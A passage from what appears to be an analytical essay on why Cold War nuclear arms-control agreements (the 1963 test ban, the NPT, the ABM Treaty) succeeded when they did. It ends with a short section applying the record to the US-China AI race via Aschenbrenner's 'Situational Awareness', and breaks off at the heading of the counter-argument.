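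At least some Soviet leaders believed that the bomb endangered everyone. Khrushchev also exploited other people's fear of it. He threatened Britain and France with rockets during the Suez crisis of 1956 and repeatedly put pressure on Berlin. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov published a calculation that each megaton tested in the air would eventually kill about 10,000 people. When he urged Khrushchev in July 1961 not to resume testing, Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to leave politics to the politicians.

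### Limits between enemies

The proposals of the 1940s required governments either to give up their bombs or hand over their uranium. In the late 1950s a group of academics and government consultants, most of them American, looked for arms limits that would help two countries that expected to stay armed and hostile. In *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, the editor wrote that he could not have assembled such a collection a year earlier.

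The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, quotes their definition of arms control, whose essential feature is "recognition of the common interest" even between potential enemies. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in Britain, defined arms control the same year as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy". Krepon (2012) points out in *Hedley Bull* that this definition covers the character, deployment and use of weapons as well as their number.

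Larsen (2002), in *An Introduction to Arms Control*, lists the three aims that Schelling and Halperin set for arms control: to make war less likely, cheaper to prepare for, and less destructive if it came. Supporters of disarmament thought weapons were a major cause of war, so fewer would always be better. Arms controllers judged each weapon by its effect on the chance of war, so some agreements might allow more weapons of a safer kind.

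They worried most about a surprise attack that neither side had planned. Suppose both countries keep their bombers on a few known airfields, so that whoever strikes first can destroy most of the other's force. During a crisis, a radar operator in one country reports something ambiguous. The leaders there do not want war, but if they wait they may lose the ability to retaliate. They also know the other side's leaders are making the same calculation, which makes an attack more likely. Both governments could end up preferring to strike first even though both would rather have peace. Missiles in submarines reduce this danger because an attacker cannot easily find them.

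Accidents and escalation were the other shared dangers. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start. A small clash could also grow into a war that neither government intended.

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in the 1960 *Daedalus* issue, Schelling (2005) wrote that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought the two sides might reach an understanding more easily if both admitted that they distrusted each other completely. He compared them to ancient rulers who exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass while still hating each other.

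Arms control drew on both framings. Schelling accepted that the Soviet Union was an enemy and that America needed nuclear weapons to deter it. But he wrote that both countries were "trapped by our military technology", which had shortened the time for decisions and given an advantage to whichever side attacked first.

People on both sides of the earlier argument objected. Larsen reports that many disarmers regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors. *Reclaiming nuclear politics* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2014) describes four critics, including Russell and Lewis Mumford, who rejected deterrence itself because they thought no country could find security by threatening mass killing. On the other side, Jervis explains that arms controllers tended to treat the two powers as interchangeable, although wars also start because an aggressive state meets too little resistance. If Moscow was aggressive,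 making its missiles safe from attack might make it bolder. Bull himself thought that political conflicts caused arms races and that arms control could not last without supportive political conditions.

A related objection, which Larsen takes from Kerry Kartchner, is that arms control stakes a nation's survival on little more than trust. Schelling argued that each side would keep to a limit because the other would drop it if cheated. This incentive works well when a violation brings only a small advantage before the other side can respond, as a few extra tests would, but badly when one violation could decide a war.

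### The moratorium and the inspection dispute

On 31 March 1958, after a large series of tests, the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing and invited others to do the same. Eisenhower went ahead with his summer tests in the Pacific. He feared nuclear war and once remarked that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". He also agreed to let Western and Soviet experts study how to detect tests.

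In August the experts reported that about 170 land stations and ten ships could monitor a ban on explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, and then none of the three nuclear powers tested for almost three years.

Schelling considered this unwritten pause genuine arms control, because each side probably refrained from testing only as long as the other did. In 1960 he asked who could say that it would not last. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and exploded dozens of bombs that autumn, including one of 50 megatons. It must have prepared in secret while still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April.

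The talks had meanwhile got stuck on underground tests. A seismograph records an underground explosion as a tremor, and thousands of earthquakes a year produce tremors of similar size. Data from American tests in October 1958 showed that telling explosions from earthquakes was harder than the experts had thought. Then American physicists calculated that exploding a bomb in a very large underground cavity could muffle its tremor several hundredfold. Schelling warned that negotiators should expect such problems in every case, because somebody could always find a new way to cheat after the last one had been solved.

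The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 it asked for about 20 visits a year, and the Soviet government offered three. The Americans feared that undetected tests would let the Soviet Union catch up. Khrushchev regarded inspection as spying, and he also had a military reason for secrecy, because he had far fewer missiles that could reach America than he claimed. By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their request to seven visits, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three.

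Neither government knew how many inspections would deter cheating, so neither could precisely justify the number it was bargaining for. Unlike the dispute over Baruch's plan, this one concerned a few visits to the sites of seismic events, and a narrower treaty could avoid the disagreement.

### The Cuban crisis and the treaty of August 1963

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war in the thirteen-day crisis that followed. Jervis cites Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to Kennedy, who recalled that near the end of the crisis the president feared "human error" more than Khrushchev's intentions. He had good reason to, because on 27 October a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. Both leaders had now experienced the danger that Schelling and his colleagues had described.

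In his letter to Khrushchev of 28 October, Kennedy welcomed the removal of the missiles and proposed giving priority to a test ban and to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, known as the "hotline", because messages had been subject to long delays during the Cuban crisis.

The crisis's role in bringing about the test ban is harder to establish. The best evidence for it is that Khrushchev changed his position on a partial ban. Eisenhower had proposed a ban confined to the atmosphere in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered one covering the atmosphere, space and the sea in August 1962. Khrushchev refused both. He accepted a partial ban on 2 July 1963, three weeks after Kennedy had called for better relations in a speech at American University.

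The argument over inspections went on for months after the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis probably made both leaders want an agreement more, but both countries had also finished major test series by the end of 1962, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China had become much worse. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty made an agreement possible.

Aircraft could pick up debris from an explosion in the air, as American aircraft had done in 1949. Instruments could also detect the pressure waves, and sound from an underwater explosion travels across oceans. Each government could watch for these signs from outside the other's territory, so the treaty provided for no inspectors. Negotiators initialled it in Moscow on 25 July, after ten days of talks. The treaty also bans any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country carrying it out, and it lets a government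 withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

The Joint Chiefs supported ratification only with four safeguards, which Kennedy promised in September. The United States would run a large underground test programme, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improve its ability to detect Soviet tests. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

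Both framings appeared in the debate over ratification. In a television address on 26 July, Kennedy said the number of children with cancer in their bones might seem statistically small, but this was not a statistical issue. Senator Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, told colleagues he did not want his tombstone to record that he had known what happened at Hiroshima and had not taken a first step.

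Teller told senators that ratifying the treaty would give away the country's future safety, mainly because it would hold back work on missile defence. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, testified that he would have opposed it if the government had not already signed. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, used the Soviet threat to argue for ratification. He said the United States was ahead and had more experience with underground testing, so the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong the American lead. A senator could therefore vote for the treaty out of fear of the bomb or in the hope of staying ahead of Moscow. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

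France and China refused to sign the treaty. France had tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and still needed tests in the atmosphere to develop a hydrogen bomb. Charles de Gaulle also argued that the treaty took no weapons away from the powers that already had them. China was about to test its first bomb, even though the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help in 1959. The Chinese government called the treaty a fraud meant to protect a nuclear monopoly and proposed a world conference to abolish all nuclear weapons. Vuori observes that security claims made on behalf of everyone often lend legitimacy to narrower interests. The Chinese accusation was partly fair, since Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. It was also self-serving, because China tested its own bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

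The treaty passes the first two steps of acceptance and partly passes the third. Many people believed that the tests were dangerous, and two rival governments made ending them in the air their policy. Those governments gave up tests that their generals wanted, but the sacrifice was modest because they could still test underground. It is hard to tell how much of the limit came from fear of fallout, because the tests that spread the most fallout were also the easiest to detect. Governments worried about contamination and governments worried about cheating would have drawn the line in nearly the same place.

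The treaty also removed a reason to protest. The arms race continued, but testing moved underground, where it no longer contaminated milk. According to EBSCO's account, SANE's membership declined faster once people worried less about fallout, and *From Activism to Apathy* traces the fading of American nuclear activism from the year of the treaty.

### The agreements of 1968 and 1972

The later agreements also left most of the rivals' arsenals alone. The table compares all four.

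| Agreement | Limit | How governments checked | What kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No tests in the air, in space or under water | Each side's own instruments, from outside the other's territory | Underground testing and new warhead designs |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States without nuclear weapons may not acquire them; nuclear states may not help them | The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian plants in states without the bomb | The arsenals of the five nuclear states |
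| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptors at each | Satellites and other national means; no interference with them | Offensive weapons |
| Interim agreement, 1972 | Five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | The same | Warheads per missile, accuracy and bombers |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty placed the heaviest demands on countries without the bomb. West Germany, Japan and Sweden could all have built one. In return, members without nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear power, and the nuclear states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

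Washington made the one real concession between the rivals by giving up a plan for a jointly crewed NATO missile fleet, which Moscow feared would give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. Otherwise, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed mainly that other countries should not have nuclear weapons. This resembles Senator McKellar's view in 1945 that the bomb was dangerous in anyone's hands except America's, but with more countries exempted. The treaty passes the third step for many non-nuclear states but only barely for the rivals.

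The ABM Treaty limited anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. Although these weapons only defend, they can make a first strike more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side can shoot down 100. Its defences would hardly matter if the other side attacked first with its whole force. But if the defended side struck first and destroyed 900 missiles on the ground, it could stop all 100 that survived. The other side would then build more missiles to overcome those defences.

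Soviet leaders at first rejected this reasoning. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara urged the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributes much of this change to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and whose knowledge governments rely on. Its members included scientists who advised the White House and strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Some had come to arms control through defence work. Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, had helped direct a 1957 study of how to protect Americans from nuclear attack and concluded that it was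 impossible.

In Adler's account, the experts developed the theory, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. The first attempts to persuade Soviet experts went badly. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western delegates expected to convince the Soviet side by logical argument, but the two delegations could not agree on what to discuss. The two sides kept meeting at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. At a Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defences, but Soviet participants resisted the argument at the time.

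Adler's explanation fits both the change in the Soviet position and the treaty's terms, which closely followed the American theory. But Soviet leaders could have wanted the treaty without accepting the theory, because their defences around Moscow were expensive and easy to overwhelm, and they knew the Americans might build better ones. Many American officers also found the theory odd, because it seemed to imply that the United States should leave Soviet missiles safe from attack. Jervis thought in 1991 that political change inside the Soviet Union had done more for arms control than clever ideas had, but he was thinking mainly of the Gorbachev years, and the 1972 agreements came without any such change.

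Of these agreements, the ABM Treaty comes closest to passing the third step. Both governments agreed to leave most of their own people undefended, on the reasoning that the interaction of the two arsenals endangered both countries. But they gave up less than this suggests, because neither had a defence that could stop a large attack. In 1969, the American Senate had come within one vote of blocking deployment of a missile defence.

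The interim agreement did much less. It froze the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes, with higher ceilings for the Soviet Union, when the United States had no plans to build more. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The Americans were already replacing single warheads with three or more that could hit separate targets, and the Soviet Union soon followed. Together the two countries added several thousand warheads by the end of the decade without breaking the agreement.

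## Explanations of when the weapon was accepted as the threat

The American and Soviet governments failed to agree on international control between 1946 and 1950 and began work on hydrogen bombs. They then signed several agreements limiting nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1972. Officials in both countries knew for most of this time how destructive the bomb was, so knowledge of the danger cannot explain why the limits came when they did. Scholars have looked for explanations in how governments framed the danger, how early they agreed about it, the state system, and the practical problem of inspection.

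### When great powers put the nation first

In his dissertation, Nathan Sears compared ten attempts to make governments treat a danger as a threat to all humanity, from atomic energy in the 1940s to the ozone hole and climate change. He argued that such attempts fail when the great powers do not agree that everyone is in danger and that only extraordinary action will help. A competing claim that the nation's survival is at stake usually prevents this agreement. Mutual restraint and a military build-up tend to undermine each other, so a government has to put one of them first.

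The early nuclear decisions fit this account well. The United States kept making bombs while Baruch negotiated, and in January 1950 Truman reportedly asked only whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb.

Sears's other cases are harder to classify. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a Cambridge researcher who knew him, describes the dissertation's puzzle of why great powers agreed to act against nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause), but did not agree on international control of atomic energy or a ban on nuclear weapons. Belfield doubted that the treaty against biological weapons was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He considered the limits on missile defence an excellent example of great-power cooperation. With only ten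 cases, reclassifying one or two would matter a good deal.

Sears's definition of failure could also be called circular. He counted an attempt as a failure when a credible speaker warns that humanity is in danger and offers a way out, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger. If a historian concludes from Truman's approval of the hydrogen bomb that the national framing won in 1950, the historian cannot then use that victory to explain the approval.

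A historian can avoid circular reasoning by identifying the framing from documents written before the decision. Ten weeks before Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, the Joint Chiefs wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have it, so the framing helps explain the 1950 decision. For 1963, the same method counts against Sears's argument. McNamara told senators that the test ban would prolong the American lead, so the national framing was strong even when both governments accepted a limit.

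Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival* adds a reason why the national framing is so durable. It treats deterrence as a securitization that competes with the securitization of humanity. A government that relies on deterrence must keep treating its rival as a mortal danger. It can do this without speeches, through war plans and budgets that officials renew every year, while people who warn about the bomb have to win attention again each time.

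Lewis-Jones wants the claim about humanity to "overwhelm" deterrence, perhaps through a supranational body that would take over the weapons. He contrasts the physical threat of annihilation with threats to the symbols of a state. This contrast fits the early Cold War poorly, because Soviet bombs could physically destroy American cities. His position is also hard to reconcile with his 2025 article, where he argues that protecting humanity will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security.

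The treaties of 1963 to 1972 support the view in the 2025 article. None of them replaced deterrence, and American experts wanted the ABM Treaty because they thought it would make deterrence more stable. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and supporters of the ABM Treaty combined disarmament, stability and military advantage. If that is right, governments needed a text that people who feared the bomb and people who feared Moscow could both support, and they could agree on one without deciding which framing was correct.

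### Early doubts and later costs

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work but gives more weight to timing. When the bomb was new, the United States had only a few, and its alliances and war plans did not yet depend on a large stockpile. But people then disagreed about whether the bomb endangered humanity. Truman was only half persuaded that it required international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most leaders recognized the danger, whole military systems relied on the weapon. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects.

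The second part of the argument is that deterrence makes major wars rarer but much more destructive if they come. People alive today receive most of the benefit, and later generations bear much of the risk. A formula in Uchaev and Kvartalnov's *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (2023) shows how this could happen. If the chance of nuclear war is p in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one nuclear war in n years is

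1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the risk is about 4 per cent over a president's four-year term but about 63 per cent over a century. Each president in turn could decide that disarmament is more dangerous than a 4 per cent risk, until a war came.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the risk stays constant. If the annual risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a fifth every year, the total never exceeds 5 per cent. (Uchaev and Kvartalnov write that it falls by 80 per cent a year, but that would give a total just over 1 per cent.) They find both a constant risk and a steadily falling one implausible, because the danger has risen and fallen with international crises.

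Control probably also demanded major concessions from the start, given what the Baruch Plan would have required of Truman and Stalin. And the superpowers reached their agreements after they had built large arsenals, when a simple version of the lock-in argument would lead us to expect less cooperation. The argument can account for this, since the agreements left the arsenals in place, but it does not explain why the first came in 1963. Lock-in also explains why the great powers kept nuclear weapons better than it explains how many they kept, since the world's stockpile has fallen from more than 70,000 weapons in the 1980s to about 12,000. Nor did it prevent South Africa from dismantling its six bombs around 1990.

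### States that expect to last

Uchaev and Kvartalnov think the difficulty comes from living in a world of sovereign states with no authority above them. A state asks its citizens to treat it as the thing most worth dying for. They can do so only if they assume humanity will survive whatever happens to one country. Nuclear weapons undermine that assumption. Rulers in absolutist France and early modern England also saw a danger in talk of the end of the world, and they banned apocalyptic prophecies.

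This explanation predicts that people who take the end of humanity seriously will want to limit sovereignty, and that officials who work within the state system will come to treat the bomb as something civilization can live with indefinitely. Some officials and strategists do the latter by denying that a nuclear war would be catastrophic. Others trust a technical solution, such as the missile defence that President Reagan proposed in 1983. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) call treating a threat this way "eternalization". They examined the debates over atomic control in the 1940s and climate negotiations from 1987 to 1992, and concluded that policymakers in both were inclined to eternalize the threat.

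The first prediction fits activists well. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned of human extinction and said that abolishing war would require limits on sovereignty. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which promoted the 2017 ban treaty, emphasizes humanitarian harm and does not challenge the state system.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov also cite the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed a powerful international authority to protect mankind from atomic war. The report is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, the passages they quote do not mention extinction, and because its consultants arrived at international ownership by studying why inspection would fail.

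The theory's main weakness is that it cannot explain why rivals refused a limit in 1946 and accepted one in 1963, since the state system was much the same in both years. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could answer that arms control is also a form of eternalization, since it makes the bomb seem manageable. The ABM Treaty, for example, was of unlimited duration. But if both building weapons and limiting them confirm the theory, it rules out very little.

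Their claim that no attempt has succeeded also depends on a strict standard of success. Global Governance Forum's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) describes partial limits that accumulated slowly, including bans on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed. Dalaqua (2011), in *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, applies a looser standard to campaigners after the Cold War. The campaigners did not get the abolition treaty they wanted, but their warnings gave them "a loud voice" in military affairs. That influence resembles the first step of acceptance more than the third.

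### What inspectors can see

Two governments could both accept that the bomb endangers everyone and still fail to agree on a limit. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that arming is expensive, so two rivals should prefer an agreement that gives them the same balance of power at lower cost. Coe and Vaynman consider fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals don't make such an agreement, incomplete because an honest government could prove its honesty by allowing inspections. The problem is that inspectors would see more than whether the government was complying.

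In their model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to make cheating risky enough that it does not pay. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned. A simplified version of the first requirement is

p × L ≥ (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance of detection, L is what a cheater loses if caught, and G is what it gains if not. If L and G are equal, the chance of detection must be at least 50 per cent.

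The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Coe and Vaynman. Suppose each visit has a separate 10 per cent chance of finding a violation. Six visits then have a 47 per cent chance of finding one, and seven have a 52 per cent chance. Suppose also that the host can safely reveal a fifth of its missile sites, and that every visit exposes new ones.

| Situation | Chance that satellites alone detect cheating | Visits the monitor needs | Sites each visit exposes | Visits the host can allow | Outcome |
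|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few secrets nearby | 0% | 7 | 2% | 10 | Agreement on 7 to 10 visits |
| Many secrets nearby | 0% | 7 | 5% | 4 | No agreement |
| Many secrets, some satellite coverage | 40% | 2 | 5% | 4 | Agreement on 2 to 4 visits |
| Many secrets, better satellites | 50% | 0 | 5% | 4 | Agreement without inspectors |

If inspections revealed only violations, the two sides could always find an acceptable level of inspection, even if they were strongly tempted to cheat and did not trust each other. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

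The trade-off also helps explain why abolition is harder than a partial limit. Ten hidden bombs add a tenth to the cheater's arsenal if each side may keep 100, but they give the cheater a monopoly if nobody may keep any. Because the gain from cheating is much larger under abolition, the monitor needs a better chance of catching it and has to see more. The Baruch Plan was an attempt to agree on zero bombs with the Soviet government, one of the most secretive in the world.

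In a 1951 report, the CIA advised limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it regarded inspections as the only way to make sure the Soviet Union complied. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside.

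Iraq in the 1990s shows how badly one side can misread the other. The office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him personally, so inspectors investigating the concealment would learn about his security too. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Saddam obstructed inspections even though he no longer had the weapons, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he did.

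Coe and Vaynman's most useful Cold War evidence is a comparison of two similar proposals. Negotiations in 1964 over a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers failed, but the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded. They attribute the difference to better satellites. But in 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have made that gap permanent. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more than the United States, so it would have had good reason to accept limits even if satellites had not improved.

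The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a similar case. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty provided for narrower inspections, and American engineers devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had also decided by then that its generals exaggerated the risks of inspection, so political change may have made the trade-off seem milder.

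Two cases from the test ban debate count against the theory's stronger claim that governments will make an agreement whenever they can monitor it well enough. In 1950 American aircraft could probably have detected a large hydrogen bomb test, but Washington never proposed banning such tests. In 1959 Khrushchev refused a ban on atmospheric tests that both sides could have monitored from outside. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, both governments have to be open to a deal before the details of verification can matter, and that condition was missing in both cases.

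### Six conditions and five decisions

The explanations suggest more specific conditions that might have made a limit possible. The table compares these conditions across the main decisions. The 1950 entries refer to a possible agreement not to build or test the hydrogen bomb.

| Condition | 1946: Baruch Plan | 1950: hydrogen bomb | 1963: test ban | 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1972: ABM Treaty |
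|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides vulnerable | No; only America had bombs | Barely; the Soviet arsenal was tiny | Yes, unequally | Yes | Yes, about equally |
| Harm visible without an enemy attack | No | No | Yes; fallout | Little | No |
| Verification from outside | No | Large tests, probably; laboratory work, no | Yes | No; inspectors visited states without the bomb | Yes; satellites |
| Arsenals left intact | No | Yes; atomic bombs would remain | Yes | Yes, for five states | Yes, for offensive weapons |
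| Shared interest against third countries | No | No | Yes; they wanted to slow the bomb's spread | Yes; the main purpose | Weak |
| Recent crisis between the rivals | Yes; Iran | Yes; Berlin | Yes; Cuba | None comparable | None comparable |
| Result | No agreement | America built it | Limit on testing | Limit mostly on other states | Limit on missile defence |

All three treaties came when both rivals were vulnerable, and they left both offensive arsenals intact. None required either rival to admit the other's inspectors. Visible harm and a shared interest against third countries were each present in only some of the cases, so neither was necessary for a treaty.

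The two early failures and the test ban each came soon after a crisis. The Iranian and Berlin crises gave American officials more reason to fear Stalin. The Cuban crisis also showed Kennedy and Khrushchev that they could lose control of their own forces, which was a reason to fear the weapons. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence policy, governments have managed arms control in both tense and calmer periods. The decisions in the table fit this pattern, though there are only a few of them.

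With six conditions and five decisions, many theories would fit equally well. The conditions also tended to occur together. Once both countries had large arsenals, any realistic limit had to leave most weapons in place. Satellites improved in the same decade, and both powers then had a strong interest in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The decisions were not independent either, because the 1972 negotiators had learned from the earlier treaties.

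Relying on famous decisions can also mislead. In 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions on the continent and allows members to inspect each other's stations at any time. Neither government kept important military secrets there, which, in Coe and Vaynman's theory, explains why both could accept inspectors. But neither gave up much, so the treaty is little evidence of what they would have accepted at home.

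### The Soviet test and nine years of fallout

The American response to the Soviet atomic test of 1949 is evidence against the idea that vulnerability produces restraint. Public support for talks rose for a few months, but the government approved the hydrogen bomb and, after the Korean War began, a rapid military build-up.

One possible explanation is that leaders react differently to a vulnerability they think is permanent than to one they hope to escape. In 1950 American officials still believed a more powerful weapon would keep them ahead, so they saw the Soviet test as a reason to hurry. By 1967 McNamara was urging the Soviet government to limit missile defences because he thought neither country could protect its cities. War on the Rocks likewise links some arms control agreements to an acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability.

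This distinction fits the record, but it is easy to draw in hindsight. A historian who uses the start of serious negotiations to date when leaders accepted vulnerability will naturally find that acceptance came first. We need separate evidence, such as McNamara's private estimates or Soviet planning documents, to know when leaders gave up hope of escaping vulnerability. Even in 1972 they had not given it up completely, since both sides kept improving their offensive missiles.

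Fallout raises a different timing problem, because the Bravo test made its dangers public in March 1954 but the test ban came more than nine years later. The delay is somewhat shorter if we count the unwritten pause in testing that began in 1958. But Khrushchev refused an atmospheric ban in 1959 even though people knew about fallout, governments could detect the tests from outside the testing country, and the ban would have left every arsenal intact.

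By July 1963 Khrushchev had several new reasons to agree to a test ban, including the Cuban missile crisis and his quarrel with China, and we cannot tell which mattered most. Long-standing conditions made an agreement possible but did not determine its timing.

### Acceptance or a cheap measure

The test ban may show that two governments recognized the danger of the weapon, or only that they found a limit they could accept. It required them to give up little, since both could go on testing underground.

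Ease of verification cannot fully explain which tests the negotiators chose to ban. Large underground explosions were detectable too, and in February 1960 the Eisenhower administration had proposed banning those above a certain seismic strength. Yet the 1963 treaty set no limit on the size of underground tests. The lack of a limit is consistent with a concern about contamination, which the parties promised to end in the treaty's preamble, but also with a wish to keep developing large weapons.

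If atmospheric tests had produced no fallout, Kennedy and Khrushchev might still have wanted a treaty to improve relations and slow the spread of the bomb. But Kennedy would have lost one of his main public arguments, and negotiators would have had no obvious reason to treat atmospheric and underground tests so differently. Fear of fallout probably influenced which tests the treaty covered, even if it did not determine when the two leaders signed.

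The American and Soviet governments accepted a narrower claim than the one the scientists had made in 1945. They agreed that open-air nuclear tests harmed people whoever carried them out, but not that their own arsenals were too dangerous to keep. The ABM Treaty came closer to that broader claim.

### Security in humanity's name

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question an assumption behind most of the explanations so far, that the world would be safer if governments accepted that humanity was under threat. They warn that whoever declares humanity to be in danger can also decide who counts as humanity and which measures will protect it, so powerful states may present their own interests as everyone's. They also doubt that the idea of security, which developed around the sovereign state, can be applied to the whole planet without bringing emergency powers with it. Their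 most extreme example is a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that they think would lead to worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

The nuclear record gives them some support. In February 1946 an American commodore, Ben Wyatt, asked the people of Bikini to leave their atoll so that the United States could test bombs there "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". The inspectors in Iraq acted for the United Nations, but their visits also helped the CIA. Sears acknowledged the problem in a message that Belfield quotes, writing that his own work was guilty of "papering-over difference" to create a single humanity.

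But weaker states have also used this language for their own purposes. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, began the United Nations campaign for a treaty against their spread. Most of the governments that voted for the 2017 ban were neither great powers nor members of a nuclear alliance. The 1968 treaty was unfair more because of its terms than because of the claim that the bomb endangered everyone.

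## What the nuclear record suggests about AI and China

People who worry about advanced AI disagree much as Americans once did about the atomic bomb. Some think the technology endangers everyone, whoever builds it. Others think the main danger is that China will build it first, and that a strong American lead is the best protection. Both groups are mostly concerned with future systems, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with human-level abilities, and superintelligence, which means AI that surpasses people.

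### The case for treating China as the threat

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the AI company OpenAI, made the best-known case for the second view in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
2. China can catch up by building faster and stealing what it lacks.
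3. A dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent and threaten other countries.
4. A treaty would not hold, because a country that broke it would gain too much.
5. Therefore the United States and its allies must stay well ahead, and spend part of their lead on making the technology safe.

Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He expects automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the leading country could find a rival's nuclear submarines and destroy its deterrent.

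He calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful", and his objection is the hardest part of the argument to answer. The arms control of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained much by secretly building more. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be less stable, because a cheater could end up with the only bombs. He thinks restraint on AI would resemble such a ban, since a few months of secret work might produce a decisive lead.

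This would be demanding. Under the simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's condition for monitoring, if a cheater would gain nine times as much by succeeding as it would lose by being caught, the other side needs a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

Aschenbrenner also takes the danger of the technology seriously. In *Parting Thoughts* he lists three principles: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "We need to not screw it up". He worries about new biological weapons and AI systems that people cannot fully control. He thinks developers may need to stop for six months at a critical point, which they would have time to do with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. Once America was clearly going to win, he would have it offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China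 would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

Aschenbrenner's position is closer to Bertrand Russell's in the late 1940s than to that of Groves, who wanted only to keep the monopoly. Russell also wanted to use a temporary advantage to make the rival accept rules. But he wanted to hand the weapon to a world authority, while Aschenbrenner would leave superintelligence under American control.

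### The case against racing

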